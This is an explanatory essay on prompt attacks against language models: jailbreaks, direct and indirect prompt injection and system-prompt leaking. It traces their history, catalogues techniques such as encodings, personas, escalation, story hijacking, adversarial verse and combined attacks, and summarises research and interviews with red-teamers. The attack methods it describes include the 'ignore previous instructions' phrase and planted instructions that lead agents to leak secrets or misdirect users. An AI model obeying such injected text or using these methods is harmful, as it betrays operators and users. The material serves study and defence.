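# Hacking generative models with ordinary language: prompt attacks and their psychology

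## What a prompt attack is and what counts as hacking

A prompt attack is any input written to make a generative model do something its developer or operator did not intend. The targets are mostly large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Attackers use ordinary language. They argue with the model, give it a role in a story, pretend to be someone else, or leave an instruction in a web page or email that they expect a model to read. They do not need access to the model's code or any programming skill.

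Prompt attacks became public in 2022 and have since become a standing concern of computer security. In August 2026 the Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit foundation that ranks software risks, published the third edition of its list for applications built on language models. Practitioners again ranked prompt injection, one kind of prompt attack, first, although fairly few incidents have been recorded, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* (2026). Writers often call these attacks hacking. Whether they are right depends on what the word means and on what happens when an attack succeeds.

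### How a model receives its instructions

A language model works on tokens, which are words, parts of words or punctuation marks turned into numbers. Given a sequence of tokens x₁, …, xₙ, it computes a probability for every token that could come next, p(xₙ₊₁ | x₁, …, xₙ). The software around the model picks one of the likely tokens, adds it to the end and runs the model again on the longer sequence. A reply of a few paragraphs takes several hundred of these steps.

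An online garden shop, for example, might have a chatbot on its site. The shop, known as the operator, rents the model from a developer such as OpenAI or Anthropic and writes a system prompt, a set of standing instructions that customers do not normally see. The prompt might tell the bot to answer questions about plants and orders, stay polite, offer no discount above ten per cent and keep these instructions confidential. When a customer types a question, the shop's software joins the system prompt, the conversation so far and the new question end to end in one sequence. If the bot looks something up, such as reviews of a spade, that text goes into the same sequence. Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, describe the result as one continuous stream, which in newer models also holds the model's own intermediate reasoning.

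Markers divide the stream into roles, showing whether each stretch came from the operator, the user, the model itself or an outside tool such as a web search. The roles are ranked, so the system prompt outranks the user, and retrieved text may inform the answer but not give orders. In the garden shop, the ten per cent ceiling should therefore stand whatever a customer types, and the model should never treat a review as an order. But the model has to learn this ranking, and nothing in its machinery enforces it. David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre who publishes without a surname, makes this point in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (2025), where he explains that the model only ever predicts the next token.

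Developers first train the model on enormous quantities of text until it predicts well how a text continues. At this stage, the model is a poor assistant. It may answer a question with five more questions, because questions often come in lists. Developers then train it further on examples of instructions paired with good responses, and on people's judgements of which of two answers is better. The model learns to refuse through the same process, from examples in which the right response is to decline the request. In *SoK*, a survey of these attacks, Rababah, Wu and colleagues (2024) use "alignment" for this effort to bring a model's outputs into line with ethical standards, safety rules and the application's guidelines.

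A refusal is therefore a learned tendency. Training has made the model more likely to refuse after certain kinds of text, and rewording a request can change the odds. The model itself doesn't consult a list of forbidden subjects, though many developers add separate filters that screen its input and output. In an early trial, the research group Redwood Research tried to train a story-writing model to leave out violence no matter how suggestive the prompt. The model became reluctant, but clever prompt writers could always get around the training, as Astral Codex Ten recounted in December 2022. Refusals have since become harder to get around, and developers now make more limited claims. According to the programmer Simon Willison (2026), Anthropic maintained in June 2026 that nobody had found a universal jailbreak for its Claude Mythos model, meaning one method that opens up forbidden requests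 in general. This claim doesn't rule out jailbreaks that work only on particular kinds of requests.

### The main kinds, in one shop

A *jailbreak* gets a model to produce what its developer trained it to refuse. Suppose the model behind the garden shop's chatbot was trained to refuse requests for abusive letters to real people. A customer who wants one for his neighbour asks for a scene from a play in which an angry character reads such a letter aloud, and the chatbot writes the scene. The customer has got around the developer's rule, which would have applied even if the shop had never written a system prompt.

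In *prompt injection*, the model treats untrusted text as an instruction and follows it instead of the operator's or user's instructions. The injection is *direct* when the attacker types it into the conversation. For example, a customer sends a shop's bot a message made to look like a notice from management announcing a new discount policy, and the bot offers forty per cent off a spade. The model's training doesn't forbid discounts, and it would offer the same discount for a shop whose system prompt allowed it, so the attack overrode the operator's instruction.

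*Indirect* prompt injection comes from someone who has no access to the conversation. A competitor posts a review of the spade that includes an instruction for chatbots to send buyers to the competitor's site. When a customer later asks the bot to sum up the reviews, the bot sends her there, so the user is one of the victims. The possible damage grows with what the bot can do. If the shop has made it an agent with tools for issuing refunds or sending email, a planted sentence can trigger an action as well as a bad answer.

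*Prompt leaking* is the extraction of the system prompt. A customer who gets the bot to recite its instructions learns about the ten per cent ceiling and can bargain accordingly. A larger worry for businesses, as Rababah and colleagues point out, is that a competitor with the full prompt could copy a service that took months to refine. The 2026 OWASP list includes a category for "hidden context exposure", according to SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications* (2026), and leaked system prompts seem to belong there. Unlike the names of the other kinds of attack, "leaking" describes what the attacker obtains, often through a direct injection.

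### How the names arose

Preamble, an AI security company, made the earliest documented report of prompt injection. On 3 May 2022 it wrote privately to OpenAI about a weakness it had found while using GPT-3, OpenAI's language model at the time, for classification tasks. OpenAI confirmed receipt within thirty minutes and Preamble sent more examples the next day, according to *Declassifying the Responsible Disclosure of the Prompt Injection Attack Vulnerability of GPT-3* (2022). Preamble kept the matter private until 22 September. This is Preamble's own account, written partly to establish that it was first, but Selvi (2022), in *Exploring Prompt Injection Attacks*, also credits the first report to Preamble's Jon Cefalu.

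Others made the weakness public before Preamble did. On 11 September 2022 Riley Goodside, who was known for his experiments with GPT-3, posted a series of demonstrations on Twitter. He instructed the model to translate a text into French, but the text contained an instruction to disregard the translation request and output a taunt. The model output the taunt. It did so again after Goodside added a warning that the text might contain tricks and that the model must not obey them. When he proposed putting the text inside quotation marks in a fixed format, another programmer, Brian Mastenbrook, soon found a way around that too.

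The next day Willison (2022), in *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3*, argued that this was a security problem and proposed calling it "prompt injection", after SQL injection, an old attack on databases. If a careless website pastes whatever a visitor types into a database command, a visitor can type a fragment of a command and get the database to run it. Goodside's translation prompt similarly combined trusted instructions and a stranger's text in one string. In *My Lethal Trifecta talk at the Bay Area AI Security Meetup* (2025), Willison stressed that he had not discovered the vulnerability. The same month, Willison (2025) acknowledged that a Twitter user, @himbodhisattva, had used the phrase "prompt-injection attack" on 13 May 2022, four months before him.

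Within days, the new name was first applied to a public incident. On 15 September a recruitment start-up released a Twitter bot that used GPT-3 to reply to any mention of remote work. People got it to threaten to overthrow the president if he did not support remote work, and to recite its instructions, which were to respond positively about remote work. Ars Technica's headline about the incident, which Willison (2022) linked to on 16 September, called prompt injection a "hack".

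Attacks as plain as Goodside's now work much less often, but more elaborate ones can still succeed. Ye and colleagues asked several OpenAI models from 2025 to summarize a web page that contained a hidden instruction to send a file of secrets to an outside server. They counted an attack as successful only if the model uploaded the file. Ordinary injections worked in 0 to 2 per cent of attempts, except on one small model, where they worked in 26 per cent. When the researchers added text in the style of the model's own reasoning, the success rate rose to between 56 and 70 per cent.

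Jailbreaking became a popular pastime after OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. ChatGPT usually declined requests for anything illegal, but people had found several ways round its refusals by the end of the day, as a post titled *Jailbreaking ChatGPT on Release Day* recorded. In mid-December a Reddit user, walkerspider, had ChatGPT play a persona called DAN, short for "do anything now", which was supposed to be free of its limits. Slashdot reproduced an exchange in which ChatGPT's ordinary answer was that it could not tell the date. As DAN it gave a wrong date, because the persona removed the refusal without giving the model the information it lacked.

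### Where usage overlaps

Willison coined the term "prompt injection", but other writers don't always use it as he defined it. In a 2024 post quoted in maxime.sh's *Prompt Injection versus Jailbreaking Definitions*, he wrote that prompt injection attacks an application that joins untrusted input to a developer's trusted prompt, while jailbreaking attacks the safety filters in the model itself. By his definition, an attack isn't prompt injection unless trusted and untrusted text have been joined. OWASP's *LLM01:2025 Prompt Injection* (2025) classes jailbreaking as one form of prompt injection, and Rababah and colleagues found that other writers used the two terms interchangeably. Willison came to blame the term itself, saying in his 2025 talk that people guess at a new term's meaning instead of looking it up, and that anyone who had never heard of SQL injection took "prompt injection" to mean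 putting a bad prompt into a chatbot.

Sander Schulhoff had used the terms differently in his own teaching material. He explained on Learn Prompting that he revised his definitions after an exchange on X between Goodside, Willison, the security researcher Kai Greshake and a well-known jailbreaker called Pliny the Prompter.

Jailbreaks and injections partly overlap, and no definition will remove the overlap. Ye and colleagues count a jailbreak as an injection when it works by imitating a more privileged role. By that test, the customer with the theatre scene has committed only a jailbreak, because his message impersonates nobody. If he had forged a notice from the developer permitting abusive letters, the attack would have been both. The distinction still matters in practice because the remedies differ. OWASP advises that operators can build some protection against injection into their own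 prompts and input handling, whereas preventing jailbreaks takes continual updates to the model's training and safety mechanisms.

The line between a jailbreak and an ordinary request is no clearer. In June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend access by foreign nationals to two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and Anthropic responded by disabling both for all customers. The company's understanding was that officials believed someone had found a way to jailbreak Fable 5. Katie Moussouris, a security expert who read the White House's report and said that Anthropic was not paying her, gave an account of the test that Willison quotes. The testers gave the model code with known or deliberately planted flaws and asked for a security review, which it refused. They then asked it to fix the code, which it did, and through several manual steps they turned the output into scripts for testing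 the repairs. Moussouris denied that this was a bypass of any kind, since defenders need such a model to repair code. If a jailbreak means getting what the developer trained the model to refuse, this was one only if the developer meant to withhold the repair as well as the review, which cannot be determined from the wording of the request.

### Three senses of hacking

"Hacking" is at least as loose a word as "jailbreak". Three of its senses matter here, and the same prompt attack can count as hacking in some of them but not in others.

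Bruce Schneier, a security technologist, uses the widest definition in his book *A Hacker's Mind* (2023). He defines a hack as something that a system allows but that its designers did not intend. The system need not be a computer, so an accountant who finds a loophole in the tax code has hacked the tax code. The customer with the theatre scene seems to qualify easily, because the chat box accepted his message, the model continued the text as such models do, and neither the shop nor the developer wanted the outcome. The word "intend" makes the test awkward, since developers build these systems to respond to nearly anything a person might type, and it is hard to say whether they meant to allow each odd response.

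Computer-crime law uses a narrower definition of hacking, which is access to a computer or its data without authorization. This doesn't require ingenuity, so someone who guesses that a password is "password" has hacked the account. The garden shop invites every visitor to use its chat box, so a customer who talks the bot into a discount has arguably not accessed anything without authorization. A planted review that caused an agent to email out another customer's order history would be different, because the shop had not authorized access to that data.

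Programmers have long used "hacking" to mean a craft. Students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology used the word around 1960 for ingenious technical work done largely for its own sake, and the communities that adopted it have had their own skills, slang and reputations. Calling prompt attacks hacking in this sense means claiming that the people who are good at them know something others don't, can teach it, and recognize good work in one another. They may or may not be breaking rules.

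Two older practices show how the senses can combine. Phone phreaks of the 1960s and 1970s placed free calls by reproducing the tones that controlled the telephone network's switches. This worked because the lines carried both voices and commands. Prompt attackers took the word "jailbreak" from smartphone users who remove the manufacturer's restrictions, usually on their own phones, to run software it has not approved.

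There are five main views of what prompt attacks are. The first is that they are a new craft, which people learn by practice and develop in their own communities. The second is that they are social engineering, the old practice of deceiving or pressuring people into giving access or information, now used on machines that respond to language much as people do. The third, held by many security engineers, is that they exploit a flaw in software that mixes instructions with untrusted text. The fourth is that the fault lies in training, because the model learned to refuse in some situations but did not generalize this to others. The fifth is that they are not hacking, because the attacker only types words into a system built to answer them.

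## The techniques attackers use

Prompt attackers use many more techniques than the few tried on the garden shop. *Summon a Demon and Bind It* (Inie, Stray and Derczynski, 2023) catalogues them from interviews with 28 people who were trying to make language models misbehave in the winter of ChatGPT's release. It lists 35 techniques, grouped into 12 strategies, which fall into five categories. A strategy is a general approach, such as role-playing, and a technique is one way of carrying it out, such as giving the model a particular character to play. "Stop sequences" appear under two strategies, so there are 34 different techniques.

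| Category | Strategies, with their techniques | What the attacker changes | Knowledge needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language | Code and encode (iPython, Base64, ROT13, SQL, matrices, transformer translatable tokens, stop sequences); prompt injection (ignore previous instructions, strong-arm attack, stop sequences); stylizing (formal, servile or synonymous language, capitals, giving examples) | The form of the request | Technical for most codes and for stop sequences, otherwise plain language |
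| Rhetoric | Persuasion and manipulation (distraction, escalating, reverse psychology); Socratic questioning (identity characteristics, social hierarchies) | The apparent purpose of the request | Plain language |
| Possible worlds | Emulations (unreal computing); world building (opposite world, scenarios) | The world in which the request takes place | Some computing for emulations, otherwise plain language |
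| Fictionalizing | Switching genres (poetry, games, forum posts); re-storying (goal hijacking); role-playing (claiming authority, DAN, personas) | The kind of text, or the role of the model or user | Plain language |
| Stratagems | Scattershot (regenerating the response, clean slate, changing temperature); meta-prompting (perspective-shifting, asking for examples) | The number of tries, or who thinks up the attack | Little to begin with, more to do it well |

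The boundaries between these categories are loose, and other writers draw them differently. Rababah and colleagues put the DAN persona under "privilege escalation", alongside prompts that claim a superuser's rights, while Inie and colleagues count it as role-playing. The catalogue also covers only what worked on the models available during one winter, and much of it is now outdated.

### Changing the form of the request

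Some interviewees encoded their requests in ROT13 or Base64. ROT13 replaces each letter with the one thirteen places along in the alphabet, so "slug" becomes "fyht". Base64 turns any data into letters, digits and a few symbols. Training data contains enough of both for large models to read them, and an encoded question could get past restrictions that stopped the plain one. The model appears to respond to what a message means, but to refuse based more on how such requests usually look.

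Other techniques in this group borrow from programming. One interviewee got GPT-3 to respond as if it could work out its answers in iPython, a tool for running code. Another asked for SQL commands to fill a database table with a list of crimes. The most technical attacks target the model's internals, using rare strings that its token list handles badly or tables of numbers with the same dimensions as its internal layers. Few people without some training in machine learning would think to try these.

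The researchers include prompt injection here because it imitates text that an application's developer would supply. An attacker may type a mark that normally ends a stretch of text, so that what follows looks like a new instruction. The "strong-arm attack" takes less knowledge. One interviewee announced in capitals that an administrator was overriding the system, and told the model to repeat the phrase it had refused to say.

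Stylizing takes no technical knowledge. Interviewees wrote like a professor setting an assignment, tried every synonym they could think of, used capitals to suggest urgency, or gave a few examples of the answer they wanted for the model to continue. One favoured servile words such as "gladly". But politeness may not help much. *Ignore This Title and HackAPrompt* (2023) describes a competition in which more than 2,800 people wrote over 600,000 prompts against three models of the time. "Please" was among the fifty most common words, but it appeared significantly less often in successful prompts. The organizers added that later training for helpfulness might change this.

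### Changing the apparent purpose

Rhetorical attacks use moves that might also work on a person. In *distraction*, the attacker gives the model another task that includes the forbidden material. The task can be a translation, since the model's job is then to render the text faithfully, whatever it contains. The best-known example is the grandmother story, in which the user asks the model to play his late grandmother, who used to tell him bedtime stories about her time at a napalm factory. The request looks like one for comfort, and the model appears to respond to the grieving grandson and the bedtime story instead of the chemistry in it. The example could equally go in another row of the table, because the grandmother is also a fictional persona.

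*Escalating* spreads the request over several turns. One interviewee repeatedly tried to get a model to explain how to turn the world into paper clips, a standard thought experiment about machines that pursue a goal too literally. He first asked how to get more paper clips, and the model suggested building a factory and marketing the product. He then asked for a thousand tons, then a million. The model usually didn't suggest converting all the matter on Earth until he pressed it, but by then each new request was only slightly larger than one it had already answered, and its own helpful replies were part of the text it was continuing. Psychologists call the human version the foot-in-the-door technique, and later researchers borrowed the name.

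The same man gave the example of *reverse psychology*. He told the model that he was trying to do the right thing. This worked, but he was not sure why, or whether the label fit.

*Socratic questioning* has a different aim from most of the other techniques, and is better suited to testing a model for prejudice than to extracting a secret. The attacker never asks for anything forbidden. He makes a naive request, such as for a story about a violent criminal, and looks at what sort of person the model casts in the role. One interviewee laid this out in a spreadsheet, with attributes such as race, age and body type on one axis and methods of attack on the other, to see which combinations made the model fail.

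### Changing the world or the role

An attacker can also describe a setting where the model's rules don't apply. In *unreal computing*, the user has the model imitate a Linux computer and then types commands into it. If the imitated computer reports that an invented web address doesn't exist, the user tells the model to imagine that it does. In *opposite world*, the user asks what the model's virtuous character would do in a world with reversed values. *Scenarios* use more realistic situations. One interviewee set up a Roman gladiator fight, in which killing an opponent is part of the job, and others described an emergency in which someone would come to harm unless the model helped. In each case, the model appears to judge what behaviour is acceptable by the setting the user describes.

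Fictionalizing works on a smaller scale, using existing genres and characters instead of new worlds. One interviewee asked the model for a forum post, without saying that it should be unpleasant, and then asked for more and more unpleasant versions. *Re-storying* takes over a narrative that is already under way. One attempted defence against prompt attacks had the model imagine a named person who read every incoming request and decided whether to let it through. The attacker continued the story so that this person died of a heart attack. This ended the security check, because the check existed only as text and the model continued from the new version. Someone can carry out this kind of attack without knowing how to code if they can see how the story might continue.

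The most famous role is the DAN persona, which was set up with a long prompt in ordinary English. Science News Explores' *‘Jailbreaks’ bring out the evil side of chatbots* recounts that a model playing the part seemed to answer as an unrestricted character would, and became much more likely to give harmful information. Milder personas work on the same principle. One interviewee would ask what arguments a believer in some view would make, which commits the model to less than asking what the arguments for it are. Users can also take a role themselves by writing as someone with authority.

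DAN has become less effective. *ForgeDAN* (2025) compared hand-written DAN prompts with several automated attacks on four models, and the hand-written ones did far worse than the paper's own method. They still succeeded 41 per cent of the time on one specialized model, TranSpec-13B, so a famous and widely copied prompt could still work three years later.

### Changing the number of tries

Stratagems exploit the randomness in how the software picks each token. Regenerating a reply gives the attacker another try. If a prompt succeeds with probability p on each try, the probability of at least one success in n independent tries is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. Even at p = 0.05, twenty tries produce at least one success about 64 per cent of the time. One interviewee complained about people who regenerate a reply a hundred times, get twelve toxic ones and announce that the model is "12% toxic". The figure is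 right as a share of attempts, but at that rate an attacker who tries a hundred times will almost certainly get at least one toxic reply.

Raising the *temperature*, a setting that makes unlikely tokens more likely, makes the outputs more varied. Starting a new conversation helps because the old one continues to influence the model's responses. One interviewee explained that once a story contains werewolves, the only way to get rid of them is to go back to a point before they appeared.

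In *meta-prompting*, attackers use the model to help with the attack. They ask what it would say without a certain restriction, or show it the answer they got and the answer they wanted, then ask how they should have worded the prompt. Anyone can do this, but people who know how models work are likely to do it better.

### What has dated and what is new

Inie and colleagues acknowledged that many of the techniques they had seen no longer worked on the most popular models by the time their paper appeared. Developers read the same forums as attackers. The plain instruction to ignore previous instructions was among the first to stop working. One interviewee had already heard that it failed against Anthropic's model and wondered whether it had worked only from early to late 2022. The 2026 tests by Ye and colleagues, in which ordinary injections hardly ever worked on OpenAI's models, suggest that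 he was roughly right about simple wordings.

The ideas behind the wordings have lasted longer. For tests at the research organization FAR.AI, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Leaderboard*, gathered jailbreak methods from papers, code repositories and chat groups. They usually adapted a method instead of copying it because they expected developers to have blocked the exact wording of well-known prompts. Their collection still includes personas, false authority, ROT13, Base64 and role-playing stories, all of which Inie and colleagues would recognize. One interviewee had predicted that attacks which depend on real uncertainty about what is appropriate would outlive those that amount to an order to disobey.

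Requests in verse fit his prediction. The catalogue already included poetry, but only in the model's answer. An interviewee had asked, in prose, for a poem and got instructions for raising the dead. In *Adversarial Poetry as a Universal Single-Turn Jailbreak Mechanism in Large Language Models*, Bisconti, Prandi and colleagues (2025) put the request itself into verse. Their harmless example describes a baker who guards the secrets of his oven, then asks how to make a layered cake. The test poems also followed a short scene with one explicit instruction, but they asked for something dangerous. In the table's terms, putting a request into verse is closer to stylizing than to switching genres.

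The researchers sent 20 hand-written poems, in English and Italian, to 25 models from nine developers. They sent each poem once, with no follow-up, and the models gave unsafe replies 62 per cent of the time. To compare verse with prose more directly, the researchers had a model, DeepSeek-R1, turn 1,200 standard test requests into verse. This raised the rate of unsafe replies from 8 to 43 per cent. The effect varied widely between models. The rate rose from 10 to 72 per cent for DeepSeek's models but only from 2 to 5 per cent for Anthropic's, and Claude Haiku 4.5 was slightly safer in verse than in prose. Newer models have since replaced several of those tested, so the figures describe late 2025.

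These results warrant some caution. Three models voted on whether each reply was unsafe, and people checked a sample of 600 replies. A reply could count as unsafe for going along with a harmful request, even if it contained nothing usable. DeepSeek-R1 wrote the verse, was one of the three judges and was also one of the models tested. The work was still a preprint without peer review when *Adversarial versification in portuguese as a jailbreak operator in LLMs* (2025) addressed the subject. Still, the same judges applied the same rules to prose and verse, so leniency or strictness alone would be unlikely to produce a fivefold difference.

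*Metaphor Is Not All Attention Needs* (Sorokoletova, Giarrusso and colleagues, 2026), a study by a group that includes several of the original team, tested poems on a single open model, Qwen3-14B. It found that their success depended on an accumulation of unusual style and indirect vocabulary, and that no single poetic device, including rhyme and metre, was necessary or sufficient. When the researchers removed the rhyme from 30 successful poems, the model refused five of them. When they added rhyme to 30 refused prose requests, seven succeeded, but in all seven a gentler word had replaced a notorious one to fit the rhyme. Moving the blunt terms from the prose into the poems changed the outcomes, whereas exchanging neutral words did not.

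If that is right, the attack should also work in styles other than verse. *From Adversarial Poetry to Adversarial Tales* (2026) extended it to 40 stories written like folktales, and Sorokoletova and colleagues report that these succeeded slightly more often than the poems. The tales combine an unfamiliar style with a task that looks legitimate, so they draw on rhetoric and fiction as well as on language.

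In the paper-clip conversation, the interviewee judged by feel when to ask for more. *PsychJail* (2026) describes an automated multi-turn attack that learns to choose its next persuasive tactic from a list, based on the model's last reply. Earlier work on persuasion had mostly used fixed prompts. *Intent-Oriented Systematization of Multi-Turn LLM Jailbreaks* (2026) found that most multi-turn methods so far stay within one conversation. Researchers have done much less work on attacks split across several conversations, which are harder to detect because a defender has to connect conversations that may look unrelated.

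Attackers can also plant an instruction in the notes that some assistants save about a user, where it can take effect in a later conversation. *PIAtlas*, a classification of prompt injections by Damianakis and Psounis (2026), describes this as a new channel for familiar attacks. The planted instruction may claim authority or give a false reason, just as a typed one would.

### Three ways to a forbidden word

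Suppose the owner of the garden shop thinks the word "slug" puts customers off and instructs the chatbot never to write it. A customer decides to make the chatbot write it anyway. This is a good exercise because nothing is at stake, and real attackers practise on similar ones. One of the people Inie and colleagues interviewed wrote his own system prompt forbidding the model to reveal a certain answer, so that he would know for sure whether an attack had worked.

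The customer might first switch genres by asking for a nursery rhyme about the creature that eats lettuces, with the second line ending in "mug" and the fourth rhyming with it. When the model reaches the last word, the subject, metre and rhyme all make "slug" more likely, and only the owner's instruction makes it less likely.

He might instead ask for the animal's name encoded in ROT13. If the model replies "fyht", a filter that searches its answers for "slug" finds nothing, but the customer can still read the word. The attack has succeeded if the owner wanted to keep the idea away from customers, but not if she only wanted to keep the word off the screen.

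Or the attacker might escalate gradually. He asks which animals eat hostas at night, and the bot mentions molluscs. He asks how the ones without shells differ from snails, and then how many letters their common name has. After that, asking for the first letter seems like a small request, and so does asking for the second. No single answer reveals the secret word until the last one, and by then withholding it looks pointless.

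An attacker can also combine the three techniques. He first spends a few turns setting up a word game, which makes the request seem innocent. The game then calls for a four-line poem, which gives the model another task. The first letters of the lines spell the word from top to bottom, and this hidden spelling gets past the filter. If the poem comes out wrong, he regenerates it.

*Ignore This Title and HackAPrompt* describes a large competition in which contestants had to make a model output a set phrase, "I have been PWNED", or reveal a hidden key. Some levels blocked them from typing a word they needed. Almost every attack combined at least two instructions. Some also used technical tricks. ChatGPT tended to keep writing after the phrase, which disqualified the answer, so one team padded its prompt with thousands of tokens until the model had room for only about five more. On another level,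 the software put a backslash before every character, which broke English words into letters. Contestants got round this by writing in Chinese, where a single character can carry meaning by itself.

Later collections confirm that attackers commonly combine techniques. Damianakis and Psounis assembled 444,498 attack instructions from twenty public datasets and labelled several thousand of them by what each text does to the model. An attack can work on the instruction itself, its apparent source, how easily a filter can read it, the reason for complying, the situation or role, or the required form of the answer. Most attacks use several techniques from only a few of these six groups. The scheme overlaps a good deal with the five categories, but it classifies texts, so it leaves out pressing "regenerate", which is a way of searching for a text that works. A large number of attempts does not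 guarantee success. In two competitions in the collection, only about 2 per cent of the distinct entries achieved their aim.

Timm and colleagues systematically tested combinations of 67 building blocks for attacks. Of these, 23 can carry a harmful request on their own, such as a made-up technical manual with a missing chapter for the model to fill in. Another 21 support the request, for instance by inventing earlier turns in which the model complied. The rest are 17 ways to disguise the text and six follow-up messages, one of which asks the model to state its hesitation and then argue against it. There are more than a hundred million valid combinations.

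In July 2026 the researchers ran 1,000 random combinations against four leading models, with requests about weapons and cyberattacks. They called a combination universal if it worked on more than 75 per cent of the requests in at least one field. They found 63 of these for Grok 4.5 and 18 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, but none for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. The last two results cover only ready-made attacks, since the researchers left out methods that adapt to the target's replies.

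Layering disguises on a request can make the model's answer worse, because solving the puzzle may leave less capacity for answering. Researchers call this loss the jailbreak tax. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured it at Anthropic with 28 jailbreaks in *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*. When jailbroken, the small Claude Haiku 4.5 lost an average of 33.1 per cent of its benchmark performance, while the more capable Opus 4.6, at its highest reasoning setting, lost 7.7 per cent. Elaborate attacks are therefore least likely to spoil the answers of the most capable models, which are also the most useful to attackers.

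### Images, video and voice

Many models now take in or produce images and sound, and a text attack can pass from one kind of model to another. Someone Inie and colleagues interviewed described a website that generated illustrated stories for children. A language model wrote descriptions for an image generator to draw, so an injection aimed at the language model also controlled the pictures, and the site showed people being beheaded.

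An attacker can also send the request written on an image. Timm and colleagues include this among their disguises, alongside the ciphers and for similar reasons, because the model may have had less safety training on requests in that form and a filter made for typed text may miss it. A 2024 experiment described in Science News Explores used something between text and an image, with words drawn in large letters made of keyboard characters. The chatbot could not read the drawing but could often guess the word from its surroundings. Damianakis and Psounis classify an instruction in a picture or a recording by its words alone, so they treat an order to the chatbot as the same attack whether the spade's reviewer types it or photographs it on a label.

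Some attacks that use images contain no words to classify. The attacker changes the pixels so slightly that a person sees an ordinary photograph, but the model's output changes. The idea is older than chatbots, and researchers had already used it to make image classifiers report an ostrich in pictures that looked unchanged to people. These attacks take programming and mathematics, so they are harder to carry out than most prompt attacks, and they do not resemble persuasion.

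An attacker speaking to a model that processes audio directly could use a trembling voice, an accent or hurried speech, all of which are lost when a system transcribes the caller and passes only the text to a language model. An attacker playing the grandson who asks for his grandmother's bedtime story might sound tearful, or very young. A classification based only on words would treat the tearful request and a flat one as identical. To find out whether tone makes a difference, a tester would have to keep the words fixed and vary only the voice.

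Attackers can also get a forbidden picture from an image or video generator by requesting its parts separately and combining them afterwards. Suppose the garden shop offers a video tool that will not show a slug eating a lettuce. A customer asks for a clip of a lettuce leaf in which a hole slowly widens. In a separate session, he asks for a small, wet, brown animal without a shell crossing a plain background, then joins the two clips at home. This resembles escalation, except that no request goes further than the one before it. Checking each prompt and each finished clip separately finds nothing wrong. Detecting the attack requires seeing both clips together, which the tool's owner may never do.

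## The view that it is a new craft: who the attackers are and how they think

People who see prompt attacks as a distinct craft start from cases like that of the attacker who gave an imaginary gatekeeper a heart attack. He needed a feel for stories but no knowledge of computers. Inie and colleagues claim that, for the first time, people can hack computers in natural language and without any particular knowledge of computing. Attackers can also judge their own results, because anyone who can read can tell whether a chatbot has said what it was forbidden to say.

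The claim is a little too broad. Guessing a password takes no computing knowledge either, and Inie and colleagues mention people who got past spam filters by disguising forbidden words, though they add that such simple attacks have done relatively little damage. With language models, an attacker can now address the machine itself in ordinary sentences and get something worth having. Practice still seems to help, as one would expect of a craft, though it also helps in many games. In a 2024 study of 92 participants by Yu and colleagues, which Inie and colleagues cite, people without special training managed to jailbreak models, but participants who rated their own knowledge of jailbreaking higher tended to succeed more often.

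### Twenty-eight interviews

When Inie and colleagues began their study in late 2022, attacking language models had no settled name, and companies had hardly any formal teams for it. The researchers had no established theory to test, so they used grounded theory, a sociological method that builds an explanation from what people say about their own activity. They first approached the most active people in online discussions of jailbreaks, then asked each of them to suggest others (snowball sampling). They interviewed 28 people by video in December 2022 and January 2023, and stopped when new interviews no longer added much.

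The recordings came to 1,603 minutes, or nearly an hour per person. From the second interview on, the researchers asked participants to share their screens and attack a model live, since people with a practical skill often cannot describe it without demonstrating it. They then attached 265 labels to more than 2,000 passages, sorted the labels into 16 groups and arranged the groups around one central category, the activity of attacking models.

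The participants included professors, software engineers, an artist, a game designer, a penetration tester (someone paid to break into computer systems) and a person who handled inventory at a cannabis farm. Eight had doctorates, and two gave high school as their highest education. Simon Willison, Riley Goodside and Kai Greshake were among those who agreed to be named, so the sample includes several of the people who made prompt injection public and argued over what to call it. One participant estimated that the active scene on Twitter had a dozen people at most.

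### Many names and five traits

When asked what they called the activity, six participants said prompt engineering, four red teaming, four prompt injection, three gaming, three hacking and two jailbreaking. Participants also used at least 18 other terms, including "fairness evaluation", "scrying" and "spellcasting". One person answered with a picture, *Promptmancer*, of a figure with a skull-like face who appears to move shapes on a wall without touching them.

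Inie and colleagues chose the term "red teaming" because of five traits they found in the interviews. One is that the activity is *limit-seeking*. A participant said that prompt engineering means getting a model to do what you want, while red teaming means getting it to do what you want but its creators don't. The same people also used models in ordinary ways, in one case to look for a recipe for crunchy sweet potato fries, and the researchers found no sharp line between the two kinds of use.

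The activity is also *non-malicious*, at least by the participants' own account, and *manual*, in that a person writes the prompts. It is a *team effort* in that participants constantly borrowed from one another, though most belonged to no formal team. They were careful to give credit. One man who had collected jailbreaks in a blog post was keen to point out that other people had come up with most of them.

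The fifth trait, an *alchemist mindset*, is a willingness to try combinations without knowing why they work. Most participants felt that "engineering" implied more planning than they saw in their own work, and one compared it to hacking at something with a machete. Another jokingly called prompts spells and models demons. He thought this kept him honest by reminding him that he was messing around with things he did not understand.

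Two of these traits come from the study's design as much as from the interviews. The researchers chose to study people who write prompts by hand, so they found a manual activity. They also reasoned that red teaming is by definition done by ethical hackers who share their findings, which excludes anyone who attacks models in secret for gain. The other three traits matter more to the craft view because they describe a shared aim, a community and a way of thinking.

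The participants' metaphors are less tidy. Most often they described the model as a fortress, with walls to get around, a guard to bypass and back doors to find. They also talked about pushing it into a corner, steering it, bending it or breaking it. A few treated it as something to invoke, like a god, or to subjugate, like a servant, though the person who used the word "subjugate" later asked the researchers not to put his name to it. The demon in the paper's title comes from a participant who talked of spells. He saw the opening prompts, which set the scene, as the summoning, and thought it made sense to give orders only afterwards. The demon metaphor fits what participants said about their own methods better than the fortress does, because a fortress's builder knows where the walls are, while nobody dealing with the demon, including the person who made it, knows quite what it is.

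### Why they do it

Most participants attacked models in their own time because they enjoyed it. One described getting curious about whether a model would do a certain thing, then spending an hour or two in a kind of trance of trial and error. Another asked for a fight between Tom Bombadil, the singing woodsman in *The Lord of the Rings*, and Drax, a Marvel superhero. When he didn't get one, he asked for a story in which the two sat in the woods and discussed their inner feelings. The model wrote it, and he found it a lot more entertaining.

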